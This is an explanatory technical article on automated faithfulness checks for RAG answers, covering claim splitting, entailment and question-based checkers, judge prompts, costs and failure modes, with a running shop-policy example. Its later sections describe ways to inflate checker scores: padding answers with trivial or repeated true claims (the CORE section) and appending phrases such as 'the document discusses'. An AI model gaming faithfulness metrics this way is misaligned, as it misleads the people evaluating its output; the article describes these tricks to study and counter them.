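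Getting the sufficiency labels is the weak point of this approach. An easy method is to label a context insufficient if it contains none of the documents that a benchmark lists as relevant. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that this works worse as the search step improves, because a good search finds answers in documents that aren't on the list. For a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars, the search returned a passage explaining that the enzyme responds only to glucose. The benchmark had marked that document as irrelevant, so a system would have got credit for refusing and lost marks for answering correctly.

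They tested four search methods on 858 questions from conversations, and a judge model read each set of five retrieved documents. In the clear-cut cases where the labeling method marked the context insufficient, the judge agreed 68% of the time with the weakest search method and 10% with the strongest. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since better search leaves fewer insufficient contexts to find. An audit by a different model, which couldn't see that method's labels, found a similar drop, from 70% to 21%.

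To check whether the judge had been too generous, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the disputed contexts. It got 62% to 67% of the questions right, compared with 23% to 30% where the judge agreed that the context was insufficient and 1% with no documents.

Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging sufficiency from what the retrieved documents contain. This is better than relying on a list, but the score for a refusal then depends on another fallible judge. Their two main judge models gave the same label ("yes", "partial" or "no") to only 70% of the contexts.

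## How an automated faithfulness check is built

Most automated faithfulness checks have four stages:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Drop the claims that need no support, such as greetings.
3. Decide whether the context supports each remaining claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the shop's system tells a customer, "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded. Other orders can be returned within 30 days. Return shipping is free." The sentence about sale items makes two claims, that customers can exchange them and that they can't get a refund. The other two sentences make one claim each. All four claims need support. The policy supports the two about sale items and the one about 30 days, but it doesn't mention the cost of return shipping. The formula from Es and colleagues for the share of supported claims gives

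$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

An all-or-nothing rule, such as the one in Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, fails the same answer because of the claim about shipping.

### Preparing the claims

The way a program splits the answer affects the score. If it splits only at full stops, it finds three claims in the answer above, and the score is 2/3 instead of 3/4. TruLens offers both a simple sentence splitter and a language model that looks for separate facts. Es and colleagues use a language model, and their prompt includes the question so that the model can interpret a reply such as "No".

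*MiniCheck* (2024), which describes a small model for checking claims against documents, gives an example of why a sentence can be too large a unit to check. A summary of an interview stated that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. One of the sentence's four claims is unsupported, because the expert in the interview accepted that airlines can't control the weather. A verifier that checks the sentence as a whole could easily miss this.

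Fine splitting takes a lot of computation, though. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. When the MiniCheck researchers split single sentences into facts, verification took two to four times as much computation. GPT-4's accuracy improved by only 0.3 percentage points, and the accuracy of the smaller models they tested changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. They recommend against splitting sentences until it brings a clear benefit. That seems right for a verifier that only has to accept or reject a sentence, but a developer who wants to know which part of a sentence is wrong still has to split it.

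A program can also have a language model rewrite claims that depend on an earlier sentence, for example by replacing "they" with "sale items". When the MiniCheck researchers tried this, GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the collection, but the verifiers became no more accurate. The researchers suspect that a verifier can often guess what a pronoun refers to from the document.

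Next, the program must remove anything that isn't a factual claim. Suppose the shop's answer had begun with "Happy to help!" If the program kept this as a fifth claim and the verifier found no support for it, the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. If the verifier accepted it, the score would rise to 0.8. The original Ragas prompt has no step to prevent this, since it requires at least one statement from every sentence. TruLens uses a language model to remove such statements.

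Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) use a simpler rule for chatbots in *Q²*. Their check compares answers to questions, and it ignores any question that has "I" or "you" as its subject or contains "my" or "your". This filters out opinions and small talk, but it would be a bad rule for the shop, because claims like "You have 30 days to return your coat" need checking.

### Entailment classifiers

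An entailment classifier is a model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers train these models on large collections of sentence pairs labeled by people. In a faithfulness check, the context is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Only the probability of entailment counts as support. The policy neither entails nor contradicts the claim that return shipping is free, so the claim fails.

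Early attempts to use these classifiers on whole documents did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, thought that this was because the classifiers had learned from single sentences. They therefore compared every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, the score is

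$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

The program pairs each source sentence with each summary sentence, and a classifier estimates the probability that the source sentence entails the summary sentence. The program then takes the highest probability for each summary sentence and averages them. In one example, an article of four sentences and a summary of three make 12 pairs. The highest probabilities for the three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67, and the sentence with 0.04 is the unsupported one. When the classifier compared the whole article with the whole summary, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment and missed the error.

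A single mistaken high probability can make an unsupported sentence pass this check. Laban and colleagues therefore made another version that uses the probabilities from all the source sentences, not only the highest. For each summary sentence, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins, counts the probabilities in each bin, and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. This version was about two percentage points more accurate.

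Comparing a claim with one source sentence at a time can also fail when the claim combines information from several sentences. "Customers can return a coat within 30 days and get the refund within 5 working days of its arrival" draws on two sentences of the shop's policy, and neither entails the whole claim. A developer can split the claim further or compare it with larger pieces of the policy. Laban and colleagues found that blocks of two source sentences worked about as well as single sentences.

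Whether a program needs to split the source depends on the classifier. With a classifier trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, Laban and colleagues' simpler method was right 56.4% of the time on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs, where guessing would score 50%. After they added training examples based on revisions to Wikipedia, it scored 72.1% either way. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 checks on 11 collections of texts, reports a similar result. A much larger classifier trained for the study, with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), took the whole source as the premise and did about as well as the sentence-by-sentence method.

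### Question-based checks

Another way to compare an answer with its source is to ask the same question of both. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe a check of this kind called QAGS:

1. A program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary, and a language model writes ten questions for each.
2. The program discards duplicates, very short questions and questions that a question-answering model can't answer. It keeps the 20 most probable questions that remain.
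3. The question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program scores each pair of answers by the words they share, and averages the scores.

The score for shared words is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the summary gives "5 days" and the source gives "5 working days", both words of the summary's answer appear in the source's answer, so precision is 1. Recall is 2/3, and the score is 0.8.

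In one example, the question is who scored their first try of the season in a rugby match. The summary gives the answer Kevin Sinfield, but the article gives Joel Moon. A mismatch like this lowers the score and shows the developer what is wrong with the summary. Asking more questions helps, but the gains shrink. On one set of news summaries, the correlation between QAGS scores and people's ratings was 0.42 with 5 questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

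Counting shared words fails when two answers mean the same thing but look different, such as "LA" and "Los Angeles". Honovich and colleagues therefore give the pair to an entailment classifier. The premise is the question, such as "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed?", followed by the source's answer. The hypothesis is the same question followed by the chatbot's answer. The pair scores 1 if the answers match exactly or the premise entails the hypothesis. It scores 0 if the premise and hypothesis contradict each other or the source has no answer. Otherwise, the program scores the pair by counting shared words.

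Honovich and colleagues also test the questions. A model writes a question about a phrase in the chatbot's reply, and they keep the question only if the question-answering model returns the same phrase when given the reply. If they discard every question, an entailment classifier compares the whole reply with the source.

The phrase "30 days" in the shop's answer might lead to the question "How long do customers have to return other orders?", and the answer in the policy is also 30 days. "Return shipping" might lead to "What is free?", but the policy contains no answer to that, so the claim scores 0. A reversed claim is harder to catch. If the system wrote "Sale items can be refunded but not exchanged", the program might generate the question "What can be refunded but not exchanged?", and a question-answering model could still mistakenly pick out "sale items" from the policy.

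Entailment classifiers and question-based checks work very differently, so it makes sense to combine them. *TRUE* averaged the scores from the large classifier, the sentence-by-sentence method and a version of the question-based check from *Q²*. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the combined check scored 86.0, compared with 81.5 for the best single check.

### Small models trained on synthetic claims

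Standard entailment collections contain few examples in which a reader has to check several facts against several sentences. Real errors by language models would be better training material, but people have to find and label them, so collections of these errors are small and researchers mostly save them for testing. MiniCheck instead used OpenAI models to create artificial training examples by two methods.

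One method starts with a claim written by a person, such as "The blue jacket can be exchanged but not refunded," and generates documents to go with it.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, that the customer can exchange the jacket and that the customer can't get a refund.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the refund, they might be "The blue jacket was in the winter sale" and "The shop gives no refunds on anything from the winter sale."
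3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all four sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage that leaves out one sentence, such as the one placing the jacket in the winter sale. GPT-4 also checks that the fact doesn't follow from the rest of the material, and the researchers keep the passage only if it passes.
5. A program merges the facts into every possible shorter claim and pairs each claim with each passage.

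The passage without the winter sale still supports "The blue jacket can be exchanged", but it supports neither the claim about refunds nor the full claim. If a claim has $l$ facts, a program can combine them in $2^l - 1$ ways. There is one full passage and up to $2l$ shortened ones, so the number of training examples is at most

$$(2l + 1)(2^l - 1)$$

For the claim about the blue jacket, this is 5 × 3 = 15. The same claim appears with passages that support it and passages that don't, so a model can't learn the right label from the claim's wording alone and has to check every fact against the passage.

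Because GPT-4's passages may not resemble real documents, the other method starts from documents that people wrote. A program cuts each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The researchers assume that these summaries are accurate because the parts are short. As before, they split each summary into facts and merge these facts into shorter claims. They then remove one sentence at a time from each part and use an automatic entailment check to determine which facts the remaining sentences support. They also pair each summary with the other two parts of its document, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

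Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 that earlier models had got wrong from an existing entailment collection, then trained several models. The best has 770 million parameters. It takes a document and a sentence and gives a score between 0 and 1, and the sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5.

The synthetic examples mattered much more than the existing ones. Without them, the model's accuracy on the researchers' benchmark fell by almost 15 percentage points, to 59.9%. The elaborate recipe mattered too, because a model trained on summaries into which GPT-4 had simply inserted errors did worse than guessing on examples that required combining sentences. But the recipe doesn't guarantee correct labels. When three of the researchers labelled 80 of the examples, the automatic labels matched their agreed verdicts only about 79% of the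 time.

### Prompted judge models

A general-purpose language model can check claims without special training, given suitable instructions. Es and colleagues put the context and all the claims into a single prompt. The model writes a short explanation for each claim and then a yes or no.

TruLens instead sends the judge one claim at a time, with all the retrieved context. Snowflake's published prompt has the judge fill in the claim, the supporting evidence and a score from 0 to 3, in that order. For the evidence, the judge describes where in the source the information appears, or writes "NOTHING FOUND". This order is useful because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the evidence can affect the score only if it comes first. For "Return shipping is free", the judge should find nothing in the policy and give a low score.

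The prompt's wording has some weaknesses. It describes the task as measuring "information overlap", but a claim can overlap with the policy and still contradict it. For example, "Sale items can be refunded but not exchanged" contradicts the policy using only words from it. The prompt describes high and low scores but doesn't explain the difference between a 1 and a 2. It also instructs the judge to consider indirect evidence but not to mistake it for direct support. Both instructions are sensible, but they leave the judge to decide when indirect evidence is no longer enough.

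Jacovi and colleagues use labels instead of a scale in one of the prompts for Google's benchmark. The judge gives each sentence of an answer one of four labels, as in these examples about the shop:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded." | Supported |
| "Return shipping is free." | Unsupported |
| "Sale items can be refunded." | Contradictory |
| "Happy to help!" | No attribution needed |

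The judge also gives a reason for each label and quotes an excerpt from the context for every supported or contradictory sentence. It uses the last label to set aside greetings, opinions and questions, so it carries out the second stage while checking the other sentences. An answer fails if it contains an unsupported or contradictory sentence, but separate labels help a developer see whether the system invented something or misread the policy.

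Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of three judge models, using about 400 answers that people had already labelled. The results for GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, show how much the prompt can matter:

| Instructions to the judge | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole answer | 94% | 1% |
| Judge each sentence, then the whole answer | 87% | 3% |
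| Use the four labels, and quote the closest excerpt for unsupported sentences | 53% | 12% |
| Use the four labels, and be very strict | 32% | 17% |
| As above, then check each sentence again against its excerpt | 18% | 39% |

Checking sentence by sentence made little difference on its own. The prompts that added the labels and excerpts brought a bigger improvement, but they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. Each step towards a stricter check that reduced false passes also increased false alarms. Only about 13% of the answers were bad, so the false-pass rates are based on a few dozen cases.

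*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) is strictest about details that RAG systems often get wrong. Its judge splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported, partially hallucinated or fully hallucinated, all in a single call. Only supported claims count towards the score. The judge accepts paraphrases, but names, places and dates have to match the context exactly. This rule should catch a reply that gives the wrong year. It might also reject "within a month" where the policy has "within 30 days", which is harsh but defensible, since some months have 31 days.

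### Detectors that mark unsupported words

Some checkers skip the splitting stage and look for unsupported words directly. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a small model for this task on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers, summaries and reviews in which people marked the unsupported passages. The model takes the context, the question and the answer together as input. During training, only the answer's tokens have labels, 0 for supported and 1 for unsupported.

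The finished model gives every token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. A program then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a single highlighted passage. In an example from RAGTruth, an answer about statistics states that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, while the source has "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)". People marked only the words "highest 75%" as unsupported, and the detector should highlight the same words.

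For the shop's answer, a good detector would highlight "Return shipping is free" or perhaps just "free". An editor could use the highlight to correct the reply, but highlighting doesn't directly give the share of supported claims. A developer can either apply an all-or-nothing rule that fails any answer with a highlight, or match the highlights to a list of claims.

Collections like RAGTruth take a lot of human work, and many languages don't have one. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adapts the method by having a language model write false answers and label the unsupported tokens in them. It then trains newer small models on the results and adds Danish and Icelandic to the languages LettuceDetect covers. This makes the detector much easier to extend, but the detector may be better at finding errors a model made on purpose than errors made by accident.

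### Cost and length of context

The verifiers differ greatly in how much they cost and how much text they can handle.

| Verifier | Input | Output | Speed or cost | Length of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues' sentence pairs | One source sentence and one answer sentence at a time | Entailment probabilities, combined into one score | About 430 news articles a minute | No fixed limit, but more sentences mean more pairs |
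| *TRUE*'s entailment classifier | The whole source and the whole answer | One entailment probability | Needs to run a model with 11 billion parameters | Less accurate above 200 tokens |
| Question-based checks | The source and the answer | An average score, with questions and answers to inspect | About 20 to 35 news articles a minute | Less accurate above 200 tokens |
| *MiniCheck* | One document and one sentence | A score from 0 to 1 | $0.24 for 13,000 checks | Tested on collections averaging about 100 to 1,800 words per document |
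| Prompted judge | The context and one or more claims | Verdicts with explanations | $107 for the same 13,000 checks with GPT-4 | Up to 32,000 tokens in Google's benchmark |
| Kovács and Recski's detector | The context, question and answer | A probability for each answer token | 30 to 60 answers a second | 4,096 tokens, including the question and answer |

The researchers measured speed on different hardware and texts, so only the large differences are meaningful. The GPT-4 price is from 2024, and a developer today would use a different model at a different price. But the gap exists because a judge that can write explanations is a much larger model than one that only produces a score, and that is still true.

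A developer can reduce the cost of a prompted judge by checking several claims at once, as Es and colleagues do. When the MiniCheck researchers tried this on summaries of interviews and council meetings, the cost with GPT-4 fell from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. The saving depends on the claims sharing the same context, because if a system searches for separate evidence for each claim, the judge has to read new text every time.

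Speed affects when a check is useful. Murugaraj and colleagues report that both their tool and Ragas took between 18 and 19 seconds on average to evaluate an answer. That is fine for testing a new version of the shop's system overnight, but too long to keep a customer waiting for a reply. Kovács and Recski's detector is fast enough to check each reply before the customer sees it.

The shop's three-sentence policy is short enough for any of these verifiers, but a more typical RAG system might retrieve five passages of 300 words each. *TRUE* found that accuracy began to fall when sources were longer than about 200 tokens, even with the method that compares single sentences. The large classifier and the question-based check still did fairly well on sources of more than 500 tokens. Jacovi and colleagues used prompted judges partly because they considered specialised classifiers unable to read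 long documents or do the necessary reasoning.

### Combining the verdicts

If the search step returns several passages, the program first has to combine the verdicts from each passage on a given claim. MiniCheck accepts a claim if at least one document supports it. This works when a single document contains all the evidence, but not when half of it is in the returns policy and half is on a separate page listing sale items. The MiniCheck paper suggests joining the documents in such cases, which makes the text longer and may exceed what a small model can read. TruLens avoids the problem by giving the judge all the retrieved context at once.

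The program then has to combine the verdicts on the claims into a verdict on the answer. Averaging them can hide a serious error. In Laban and colleagues' example, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the average of 0.67 would pass, but the minimum of 0.04 would fail. *TRUE* suggests using the minimum to catch small errors in otherwise accurate texts, but warns that this would also reject more good texts. Choosing between the average and the minimum is the same as choosing between the share of supported claims and an all-or-nothing rule, except that the verifier gives probabilities instead of yes or no.

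Choosing the threshold is difficult. Laban and colleagues used human-labelled examples to choose a different one for each collection of texts. In the MiniCheck paper's tests, switching to a single fixed threshold lowered the accuracy of the 50-bin version of this method by 9.2 percentage points. MiniCheck's own accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, because its scores don't need adjusting for each new kind of text. This is a considerable advantage for a team that has no labelled answers for setting a threshold.

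A developer can also combine several judges. Jacovi and colleagues calculate the share of answers that each of three judge models accepts, and average the three figures, because models tend to give higher marks to their own answers. Murugaraj and colleagues run the same check with different judge models and settings and report how closely the scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ agree:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \left(\max_i s_i - \min_i s_i\right)$$

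If three judges gave the shop's answer 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, their agreement would be 0.75. Low agreement suggests that a person should check the answer. High agreement shows only that the judges are consistent, since they may all have made the same mistake.

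## Where faithfulness checks go wrong

An error at any of the four stages can give a faithful answer a low score or an unfaithful one a high score. Better models will probably remove many of these errors, but some result from checking an answer one claim at a time against its context.

### Splitting an answer badly

Suppose the shop's system replies in the policy's exact words, "Sale items can be exchanged but not refunded", and a program splits this into "Items can be exchanged" and "Items can't be refunded". Both claims omit the word "sale". The policy doesn't mention exchanges for full-price items, and it allows refunds on them, so a careful verifier will reject both claims and the reply will score 0 for faithfulness.

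Dropping a condition can also hide an error. "Refunds on sale items arrive within 5 working days" contradicts the policy, but if the program drops "on sale items", the verifier will probably accept what remains.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fact-checking system designed to prevent this. The system breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence about each part. It then scores that evidence against the full claim instead of the part, so a condition such as "sale" still counts.

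Splitting statements too little causes a different error. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a program sometimes fails to split a statement that has several parts, and the verifier then accepts the whole statement on evidence for only some of them. "Sale items can be exchanged free of charge" could pass because the policy supports the exchange, even though it doesn't support the claim that the exchange is free.

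Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the splitting method can change a score. They took biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models and scored the same text with seven methods. Their scoring tool, FActScore, reports the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. This is a measure of factuality, but the arithmetic is the same as for faithfulness. Four of the methods gave these averages:

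| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment collection | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% |

Most of the variation comes from the parser, since the other six methods gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%. The parser turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", and 14% of its claims didn't follow from the original sentence. Splitting text into more claims doesn't necessarily change the average much. Wanner and colleagues' prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt but gave the same result.

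They recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. This would remove "Items can't be refunded", because a sentence about sale items doesn't entail it. But discarding the claim wouldn't restore the missing word "sale", so the program would still have no correct claim about sale refunds to check.

Recent models seem to split answers into claims fairly accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misrepresented its answer, 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the model had missed three claims. However, the answers were about people, science and geography, and an answer about a returns policy has more conditions that a model could leave out.

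A faithfulness check can reach the wrong verdict even when the claims are accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into smaller ones improved results when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. With less specific evidence and unreliable labels, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

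### Discarding a claim that needs checking

Programs filter claims because an answer may contain examples or hypothetical cases that no source could confirm. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting these can penalise a model unfairly. But a filter can also remove a claim that should be checked. Suppose the customer with the sale jacket gets the reply, "Don't worry, you'll soon have your money back. Sale items can be exchanged." The first sentence resembles small talk, but it makes a false promise. The answer scores 1/2 if the filter keeps that sentence and 1 if the filter discards it.

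Honovich and colleagues' rule of skipping questions about "you" could easily cause this mistake. Google's four-label prompt is safer because the judge has the policy in its input when deciding whether a sentence needs support.

### Mistaking similar wording for support

A measure that counts the words a reply shares with its source can score a false reply above a true one. The false reply "Orders may be returned within 60 days of delivery" shares eight of its nine words with a store's 30-day return policy, while the true reply "You've got 30 days to send it back" shares only two of its eight.

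In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested how measures respond to changes like these. They had a small language model alter answers in eight ways, such as changing a number, adding a negation or using the passive voice, and selected 500 of the results by hand. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks an answer with the original meaning above one with a different meaning, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

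When the change was to a number, a measure based on shared words scored 0.111, so it nearly always preferred the wrong answer. A faithfulness measure that used a language model scored 0.854 on these changes but only 0.542 on negation. Two versions of BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words, did worse than guessing on negation, at 0.297 and 0.381, because adding "not" to a sentence leaves nearly all of its words in place. The 500 answers were spread over so many kinds of change that each figure rests on a few dozen examples on average, so small differences between the figures mean little.

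Negation can also cause false alarms when it leaves the meaning unchanged. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence saying that someone was mistaken about the date of a test is rewritten to say that the person didn't realise the test was not on that date. Rewrites like this often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, another small model trained for such checks.

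This was part of a broader test of whether six measures respond to factual errors or to surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict people's verdicts from features such as word overlap, and called an example hard if the classifier was confident but wrong. All six measures did worse on hard examples than on easy ones, which suggests that they rely partly on wording. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, since a mislabelled example is likely to look hard.

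They then compared human edits that corrected a summary's errors with as few changes as possible and GPT-4 edits that paraphrased or simplified a summary without meaning to change its facts. A good measure's score should rise after the corrections and stay the same after the GPT-4 edits. Scores from QuestEval, a question-based check, barely changed after the corrections, and some other measures' scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. Only a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, consistently distinguished the two kinds of edit.

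Meaningless phrases also raised the scores. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses". Adding "the document discusses" to the end of a summary raised the average score of several measures by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. In an extreme case, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below its usual passing threshold of 0.5.

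GPT-4o-mini was much harder to fool with added phrases, but it sometimes judged a summary by what it had learned in training instead of by the source. The researchers tested this with Wikipedia facts, false versions of those facts, and an article matching each version. When the article was true, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the article was false and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%. Similarly, a judge trained on the websites of many shops with free returns might accept "Return shipping is free" even if the source didn't support it, although the experiment covered only encyclopedic facts.

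These models are old, but some of the same problems appear in later tests. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied seven harmless edits to summaries of science-fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers. The edits changed the scores of all six measures to some degree. A newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but it still had trouble with equivalent negations, particularly in the court judgments. The measures were also less reliable for claims that resembled many parts of the source, presumably because the evidence for such claims is spread out.

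### Accepting a bad inference

A verifier also has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the context. This is harder than matching a claim to a sentence, and splitting the answer into claims carelessly can make it impossible. If a program splits "The coat can't be refunded, so it was a sale item" into two claims, it drops the word "so", and the claims no longer show that the second was wrongly inferred from the first.

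In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested how well language models find errors in multi-step reasoning. They collected written reasoning from ten models on questions with a supplied context. Two question sets required combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and two came from logic exams. A step counts as faithful if the context directly supports its claims or if they follow validly from the context.

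To find out what kinds of errors the models made, Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B criticise the steps in its own words, then grouped more than 30,000 criticisms into eight categories. They repeated this on the same steps with Gemma-4-31B. The percentages below are shares within each group of four categories.

| Error | Example about the shop | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handling facts** | | | |
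| Unsupported claim | "Return shipping is free." | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Confusion | "Refunds take 30 days." | 47.2% | 44.2% |
| Neglected evidence | "The policy doesn't say how long refunds take." | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Contradiction | "Sale items can be refunded." | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| **Drawing conclusions** | | | |
| Broken rule | "The sale jacket came 20 days ago, so it can be refunded." | 27.4% | 26.2% |
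| Reversed reasoning | "The coat can't be refunded, so it was a sale item." | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Overreaching claim | "Sale items can't be refunded, so nothing can." | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Misread argument | "The policy argues that exchanges are better than refunds." | 21.7% | 25.7% |

Qwen and Gemma agreed fairly closely on factual errors, but Qwen flagged reversed reasoning almost twice as often. A developer who counts each type of error to decide what to fix may therefore choose different fixes depending on which model is the judge.

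For the final test, people labelled 2,044 steps. Pham and colleagues chose reasoning on which three judge models had disagreed, so the test is harder than ordinary use and its error rates are probably higher. People marked 44% to 49% of the steps on the Wikipedia questions as unfaithful, and 29% to 31% on the exam questions. Unsupported claims were the largest category of factual error, at 46.2%. Among errors in drawing conclusions, overreaching claims and misread arguments each made up 34.4%.

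The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 out of 100 for detecting unfaithful steps, on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.4 scored 78.5, Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.8. Gemini's score fell to 72.1 when it also had to name the kind of error. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and the gap between large and small judges suggests that these will make fewer mistakes.

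Pham and colleagues also raised Gemma's detection score from 68.8 to 77.5 by describing the error categories in its prompt. A shop could likewise describe the errors its own system tends to make, such as ignoring the exception for sale items.

Of the reasoning with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct final answer. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a full-price coat that arrived 40 days ago. The system invents a 14-day limit in its reasoning and answers "No." The policy supports that answer, so a check of the answer alone correctly passes it. But with the same reasoning, the system would wrongly refuse a customer whose coat arrived 20 days ago, and a developer who checks only final answers won't discover the invented limit until that happens.

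### Raising the average with trivial claims

The share of supported claims can mislead even when every verdict is right. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a model can raise this share without adding useful information. It can include obviously true facts, or it can repeat a safe fact in different words. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to do this for the footballer Adil Rami, it wrote that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league. Models trained to write like this can score over 80%.

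CORE, their remedy, selects which claims to count before the verifier checks them. It gives claim $i$ a weight $w_i$ and decides whether to keep it ($x_i = 1$) or drop it ($x_i = 0$), so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

The condition means that CORE can't keep both a claim and a restatement of it. Another condition limits the number of selected claims that don't follow from the sentence they came from. Each claim's weight measures how informative it is. Jiang and colleagues list statements that are true of almost anything in the subject area, such as "this person exists", and use a model to estimate the claim's probability given each one. If $p$ is the highest of these probabilities, the weight is $-\log p$. A claim with $p = 0.98$ gets a weight of 0.02, while one with $p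 = 0.2$ gets 1.61. CORE also drops claims that the listed statements entail.

Suppose the shop's system replies, "Sale items can be exchanged. You can swap things from the sale. The shop has a returns policy. Return shipping is free." The policy supports the first three claims but not the fourth, so the answer scores 0.75. CORE should keep only one of the two claims about exchanges and drop the claim that the shop has a returns policy, since that is true of almost any shop. This leaves one supported claim out of two, for a score of 0.5.

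To test the method, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, to write trivial or repetitive biographies. They scored the biographies with FActScore, with and without CORE.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
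| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, GPT-2 scored far higher for trivialities than Mistral did for ordinary biographies, but adding CORE reversed the order. In another test, the researchers inserted false facts into good biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted versions scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but this never happened with CORE.

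CORE also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, in one case from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions, so scores from before and after its introduction aren't comparable. It also depends on the models that judge entailment and informativeness, and Jiang and colleagues don't promise that it stops every trick. If the shop's system pads its answer with the policy's other two sentences, CORE would keep them because they are informative and don't repeat each other. The researchers can multiply each weight by a yes-or-no judgment of relevance, which should remove such sentences, but the resulting score no longer measures faithfulness alone.

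An all-or-nothing rule isn't open to padding, but it magnifies false alarms. As Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point out, one mistaken rejection affects it much more than it affects an average. If the verifier wrongly rejects each supported claim with probability $a$, and these mistakes are independent, a faithful answer with $n$ claims fails with probability

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

With $a = 0.05$, a faithful answer fails 14% of the time if it has three claims and 64% of the time if it has twenty. The average falls by only 0.05 in either case.

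### What a better judge can't fix

Suppose the system tells the customer with the sale jacket about the 30-day limit but leaves out the rule against refunds. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes will pass this answer, because it checks each claim separately against the context, so leaving out one claim doesn't change the verdict on the others.

*The Warrant Gap* calls evidence an "undercutter" if it seems to support a claim until the reader considers a missing condition or an omitted fact. Scoring the evidence against the full claim doesn't reveal the problem, because the condition was never in the claim. Wanner and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't account for relevant information a text omits.

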